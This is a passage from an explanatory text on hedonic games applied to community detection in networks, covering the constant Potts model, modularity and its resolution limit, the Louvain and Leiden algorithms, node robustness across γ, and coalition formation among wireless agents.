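If players can move alone, the price of stability exceeds 1 for both average and largest distances. For average distance, suppose seven players are split by position into two coalitions, {1,1,1} and {4,6,8,8}. This partition has the lowest total average distance, about 9.33. The player at 4 has an average distance of about 3.33 from its companions but would have an average distance of only 3 from the players at 1, so it joins them. No player can then improve by moving, and the total is 10.

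For the threshold cost, the price of stability is 1 if $k$ intervals of length $\lambda$ can cover all the players. The players in each interval can then form a coalition in which no two players are more than $\lambda$ apart, so every player has cost 0 and no reason to move. Otherwise, the price of stability can exceed 1.

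## What does this explain about finding communities in networks?

A *community* is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to other nodes. Researchers look for communities to find, for example, papers on the same topic in a citation network or brain regions with similar functions. They usually don't know the groups in advance, so many methods give every partition a score and search for one that scores well. If the score is the potential of a symmetric game, then a search that moves one node at a time is a sequence of improving moves, so it must stop, but it can stop at a poor partition.

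### γ as a density threshold

The constant Potts model, which the four-node network illustrates, is a score of this kind. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) introduced it in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* as a variant of the Potts model from physics, in which each particle of a magnet takes one of several states. Each linked pair inside a community adds $1-\gamma$ to the score and each unlinked pair subtracts $\gamma$, so a node with links to $d$ of the $s$ other members of its community has utility $d - \gamma s$. A node that can go off alone will leave if its utility is negative, so in a Nash stable partition every node is linked to at least a share $\gamma$ of the other members of its community. Averaging over the members shows that at least a share $\gamma$ of the pairs in each community are linked, which means its link density is at least $\gamma$.

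There is a matching condition for the links between communities. If two communities have $n_r$ and $n_s$ members and $e$ links between them, merging them changes the score by

$$e - \gamma\,n_r n_s,$$

which is positive when the density of links between them exceeds $\gamma$. The partition with the highest score therefore has a density of at least $\gamma$ inside its communities and at most $\gamma$ between them.

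Nash stability guarantees only the first condition. Suppose four nodes form a ring, $\gamma = 0.4$, and the partition consists of two linked pairs. Each node has utility 0.6 and would get $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ by joining the other pair, so no node moves. But the density of links between the pairs is 0.5, since two of the four possible links exist, and merging the pairs would raise every node's utility to $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$.

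### Modularity is also a hedonic game

*Modularity*, an older and very popular score, compares the links inside communities with the number expected if links were random but each node kept its number of links. For a network with $m$ links in which node $i$ has $d_i$ links, the value of a pair is

$$w_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the nodes have a link and 0 otherwise. Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes nothing, so this is a symmetric additively separable game. The sum of the values inside communities is an exact potential, and it ranks partitions in the same order as modularity. Improving moves therefore end here too.

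The two scores can disagree even in the four-node network, where nodes 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle and node 3 is linked only to node 0.

| Pair | Value under modularity | Value in the constant Potts model at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 and 3 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 and 1, 0 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | −0.25 | −0.4 |

Modularity gives the most weight to the link between nodes 0 and 3, because node 3 has so few links that its link to node 0 is the least expected. The modularity game has two Nash stable partitions, the grand coalition and {0,3},{1,2}, and both have potential 1.125. The only Nash stable partition under the constant Potts model at $\gamma = 0.4$ is {0,1,2},{3}.

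### The resolution limit

Under modularity, the value of a pair depends on $m$, so links far away can change whether two groups should merge. The standard example is a ring of $q$ cliques, groups of $k$ nodes that all have links to one another, with a single link between neighboring cliques. The numbers of links of a clique's nodes add up to $D = k(k-1)+2$, and $2m = qD$. Merging two neighboring cliques therefore changes the potential by

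$$1 - \frac{D^2}{2m} = 1 - \frac{D}{q}.$$

With cliques of five nodes, $D = 22$, so merging neighboring cliques raises modularity once the ring has more than 22 cliques. If we take one merged pair out of the ring and treat it as a separate network, splitting it again raises modularity. Maximizing modularity can therefore miss small communities in a large network, a problem called the *resolution limit*.

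In the constant Potts model, the same merger changes the score by $1 - \gamma k^2$, so cliques of five merge when $\gamma < 0.04$, regardless of how many cliques the ring has. Traag and colleagues call a score *resolution-limit-free* if any set of communities from a best partition is still a best partition of the network that those communities form by themselves. The constant Potts model is resolution-limit-free because removing the rest of the network doesn't change the remaining pair values. If some of the communities could be divided up better by themselves, the same change would improve the whole partition, so it could not have been a best one.

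*Local resolution-limit-free Potts model for community detection* (Ronhovde and Nussinov, 2008) had already proposed a score without the resolution limit. For networks with unweighted links, this score differs from the constant Potts model only in scale.

Removing the resolution limit does not settle which $\gamma$ to use. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, studied another adjustable score and doubted that any single global criterion can find all communities when their sizes vary widely. The constant Potts model has a similar difficulty when densities vary. Suppose a network contains two cliques with a density of 0.3 between them, and elsewhere a loose community with a density of 0.2. The best partition separates the cliques only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.3 and keeps the loose community together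 only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.2, so no single $\gamma$ finds all three communities.

### Moving one node at a time

Felipe and colleagues search for a stable partition with the following algorithm, which takes its queue from the Leiden algorithm described below:

1. Put all the nodes in a queue.
2. Take a node from the queue and calculate its utility in each community from its links there and the community's size.
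3. Move the node to the best community if that is strictly better than its current one. Otherwise, leave it where it is.
4. After a move, add the node's neighbors to the queue, except those in its new community and those already waiting.
5. When the queue is empty, put all the nodes back in and start again if any node moved in this round. Otherwise, stop.

The queue saves time by concentrating checks on nodes whose surroundings have just changed. But without the last step, it can miss an improving move, as in the four-node network at $\gamma = 0.4$ when every node starts alone and the queue order is 1, 3, 0, 2.

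| Node | What it does | Resulting partition | Still in the queue |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins 0, gaining 0.6 | {0,1},{2},{3} | 3, 0, 2 |
| 3 | joins 0 and 1, gaining 0.2 | {0,1,3},{2} | 0, 2 |
| 0 | stays | {0,1,3},{2} | 2 |
| 2 | joins the others, gaining 0.8 | {0,1,2,3} | none |

Node 3 now has utility $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and would do better alone. Node 2's arrival caused this, but the algorithm did not return node 3 to the queue because the two nodes have no link. If the algorithm refills the queue, node 3 leaves and the partition becomes Nash stable.

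This algorithm works by making improving moves, so the earlier bounds on their number apply. Each visit to a node also takes little computation. If nodes can form communities of their own and $\gamma$ is positive, a node does at least as well alone as in a community where it has no links, so the algorithm needs to compare only its neighbors' communities and being alone.

### What Leiden adds

The two pairs in the ring of four nodes show why moving single nodes is not enough. The *Louvain algorithm* deals with such cases by *aggregation*. When no single node can improve, it turns each community into one node of a smaller network and starts moving these larger nodes. If two of them stand for communities $C$ and $D$, with $n_C$ and $n_D$ original nodes and $e(C,D)$ links between them, their value to each other is

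$$e(C,D) - \gamma\,n_C n_D.$$

This game is also symmetric, so the moves end at every level. In the example, the two pairs become two nodes worth $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$ to each other, and they merge.

Aggregation can merge communities but not split them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) shows that Louvain can therefore produce communities whose parts have no links to each other. In its example, $\gamma = 1/7$ and node 0 connects two groups, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, in one community. Links of weight 1 join node 1 to nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 to nodes 5 and 6. Links of weight 2 join node 0 to nodes 1 and 4. Node 0 also has links of weight 1 to five nodes elsewhere. Once these five form a community, node 0 gains $30/7 - 22/7 = 8/7$ by joining them, which leaves the two groups in the same community with no links between them.

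The six nodes left behind have no connection between their two halves, but none of them wants to leave.

| Node | Utility if it stays | Best alternative | Utility after the split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 or 4 | 9/7 | 8/7, by following node 0 | 12/7 |
| 2, 3, 5 or 6 | 2/7 | 0, by going off alone | 5/7 |

A node that left alone would lose its links to its own half. If one half left together, all six nodes would gain 3/7, but Louvain never tests this move. After aggregation, the six nodes are a single node that Louvain can no longer divide.

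The *Leiden algorithm* adds a refinement step before aggregation. Within each community, every node starts alone again and can merge only with groups from the same community. The node and the group must both be well enough connected to the rest of that community, and the merger must not lower the score. The refined groups become the nodes of the smaller network, but they start in the communities that the local moves produced. In the example, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} have no links between them, so refinement keeps them apart. One of them can then leave the community as a unit, which raises the score by 9/7.

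Refinement chooses among the permitted mergers at random, favoring larger gains, because always taking the best one can make some partitions unreachable. Traag and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 1$ in which nodes 0 and 1 are joined by a link of weight 3. Each is also linked to all three nodes of its own triangle by links of weight 3/2, and the links within each triangle have weight 3. Nodes 0 and 1 each get 2 as a pair but only 3/2 with their triangles, so a greedy method pairs them and reaches a score of 14. The best partition puts each with its triangle and scores 15.

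Leiden runs repeatedly, starting each iteration from the last partition. Its guarantees grow stronger in three stages.

| Stage | What Leiden guarantees |
|---|---|
| after every iteration | every community is connected, and merging two communities would not raise the score |
| after an iteration that changes nothing | moving a single node would not raise the score |
| when no later iteration can change anything | moving any group of nodes from one community together would not raise the score |

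Leiden always reaches the last stage eventually, by the same argument as for single moves. Even then, the partition may not be the best one. For example, the partition with a score of 14 meets the strongest guarantee, because nodes 0 and 1 would have to move to different communities to improve it.

The last guarantee also differs from core stability, because Leiden moves a group only if the total score rises, not whenever all its members gain.

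Traag and colleagues tested both algorithms on six real networks with between 317,080 and about 39 million nodes, using modularity as the score. Up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected, meaning that Leiden could split them further, and up to 16% were disconnected. Leiden's first iteration was from 1.6 to more than 20 times as fast as Louvain's, and its best partitions had higher modularity on every network. But on a citation network with 9.8 million nodes, Leiden took more than 750 iterations on average to reach one that left the partition unchanged. A user who stops after a few iterations may therefore have a partition that could still be improved by moving single nodes.

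### Nodes that stay for every γ

Because the choice of $\gamma$ is uncertain, Felipe and colleagues look for partitions that don't depend on it. They call a node *robust* if no other community contains more of its neighbors and no other community contains fewer nodes to which it has no link. Write $d_i^k$ and $\hat d_i^k$ for the numbers of neighbors and non-neighbors of node $i$ in community $k$, and $\sigma_i$ for its current community. The node is robust if

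$$d_i^{\sigma_i} \ge d_i^k \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d_i^{\sigma_i} \le \hat d_i^k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A node is robust if it has no reason to move at $\gamma = 0$, where only neighbors count, or at $\gamma = 1$, where only non-neighbors count. Such a node also has no reason to move at any $\gamma$ in between. The *robustness* of a partition is the share of its nodes that are robust.

In the partition {0,1,2},{3} of the four-node network, nodes 0, 1 and 2 are robust. Node 3 is not, because it would have a neighbor in the other community, so the partition's robustness is 3/4. This assumes that nodes can't form a third community. If they could leave to be alone, a node with even one non-neighbor in its community would leave at $\gamma = 1$, and every community in a fully robust partition would have to be a clique.

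When the communities are all the same size, a partition that is stable at $\gamma = 0$ is stable for every $\gamma$, because a node with at least as many neighbors in its own community as in any other also has fewer non-neighbors in its own.

A fully robust partition can have a lower potential than another partition. For example, if two triangles are joined by a single link, keeping them as separate communities is fully robust, but at $\gamma = 0$ this partition has a potential of 6, while the grand coalition has 7.

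### Tests with known communities

Felipe and colleagues tested these ideas on random networks of 1,020 nodes, divided into two to six communities of equal size. Two nodes had a link with probability $p$ if they were in the same community and $q$ otherwise. The researchers varied $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10 and the ratio $q/p$ from 0.1 to 0.75, and generated 100 networks for each pair of values.

They first measured the robustness of the true partition, which was often 1 when $p$ was high and $q/p$ was low, and fell as the number of communities grew. When communities are equal in size, a node gains by moving exactly when another community contains more of its neighbors, for any $\gamma$ below 1. In the hardest setting, with $p = 0.01$, $q/p = 0.75$ and six communities, a node has on average 1.7 neighbors in its own community and 1.3 in each of the other five, so by chance many nodes will have more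 neighbors in another community than in their own. The true partition is then not Nash stable, so improving moves lead away from it.

The second experiment imitated an out-of-date partition. The researchers took the true partition and shuffled a fraction $\eta$ (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) of the nodes among the communities, keeping the community sizes the same. They then compared five methods, setting $\gamma$ to the link density of the whole network. They measured accuracy by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if a partition matches the true one and about 0 if it agrees no better than chance.

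| Method | Running time | Robustness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the starting partition | almost none | falls with noise | often among the best for η below 0.5, then falls sharply |
| one pass, moving nodes toward more neighbors | longer than local moves, but in slower code | falls with noise | often among the best for η below 0.5, then falls sharply |
| local moves only | very short, even with more noise or communities | above 0.6 even at η = 1 | better than the two simple methods from η = 0.5 |
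| full Leiden | longer, and rises with noise and the number of communities | above 0.6 even at η = 1, slightly below local moves | better than the two simple methods from η = 0.5 |
| spectral clustering | longest | low | best with two communities, often above 0.6 |

Spectral clustering ignores the starting partition and uses an eigenvector of a matrix that describes the network. Averaged over all noise levels, both versions of Leiden were more accurate than spectral clustering when there were three or more communities. When the starting partition was completely shuffled, they were more accurate only with five or six communities.

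Doing nothing can succeed because the starting partition already preserves some of the original relationships between nodes. A pair is certain to keep its original relationship only if neither node was shuffled, so the expected accuracy of the starting partition is about $(1-\eta)^2$. This is 0.81 at $\eta = 0.1$, 0.56 at $\eta = 0.25$, and 0.25 at $\eta = 0.5$. A method that moves nodes must exceed these figures to improve on the starting partition, even in networks where the true partition is unstable.

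The tests show that local moves can quickly repair a badly outdated partition when the number of communities is known. They are weaker evidence that robustness is a guide to accuracy. Felipe and colleagues found that robust partitions tended to be accurate, but their plots combine easy and hard networks, and robustness and accuracy are both high on easy networks. Showing that robustness helps to choose between partitions would require comparing several partitions of the same network.

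The networks also suit the method. Equal sizes are exactly the case in which stability at $\gamma = 0$ implies full robustness, and real communities vary in size. The choice of $\gamma$ benefits too. With $K$ equal communities, the overall link density is about

$$\frac{p + (K-1)\,q}{K},$$

which is halfway between $p$ and $q$ for two communities and still clearly above $q$ for six. The 2011 paper by Traag and colleagues found that the overall density was generally a poor choice. Their test networks had at least 1,000 nodes and communities of 20 to 100. For a community of 50 in a network of 1,000, with 15 links per node and half of them inside, the density is about 0.153 inside and 0.008 outside. The overall density of 0.015 is barely above the lower figure, whereas the midpoint they recommend is about 0.08.

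### Wireless agents that cannot go back

Other engineering uses of hedonic games also rely on single-player moves, but not always on a potential. Saad, Han and colleagues (2010) study mobile agents, such as drones, that collect data from scattered devices and send it to a receiver, in *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents*. Both the agents and the devices' tasks are players. A coalition's value rises with the data it delivers and falls with the delay, and its members share the value equally.

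With an equal split, moves based on these payoffs alone might never end, so Saad and colleagues add a rule that players give value 0 to any coalition they have already belonged to. No payoff is negative, so nobody gains by returning to such a coalition. A partition could recur only if the last player to move rejoined a former coalition, which the rule prevents.

No partition can therefore recur, so the moves end because of the rule against returning, not because of a potential. The proof requires players to remember every coalition they have belonged to, but the algorithm as written records only the coalitions a player has left. If player 1 leaves player 2 and is later alone again, player 2 could rejoin player 1, because player 2 never left the pair, and the proof that no partition recurs would no longer hold.

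The rule also changes what "stable" means. In the three-player game where everyone likes pairs, players who start from {1,3},{2} would normally return there after three moves. The rule forbids the third move, in which player 3 goes back to player 1, so they stop at {1},{2,3}. That partition is Nash stable only if the players' preferences include the ban on returning.

In simulations with five agents and up to 25 tasks, the algorithm raised the average payoff by at least 30% compared with dividing nearby tasks equally among the agents. When tasks appear, disappear or move, players can clear their histories and start again, so that they can rejoin former coalitions.
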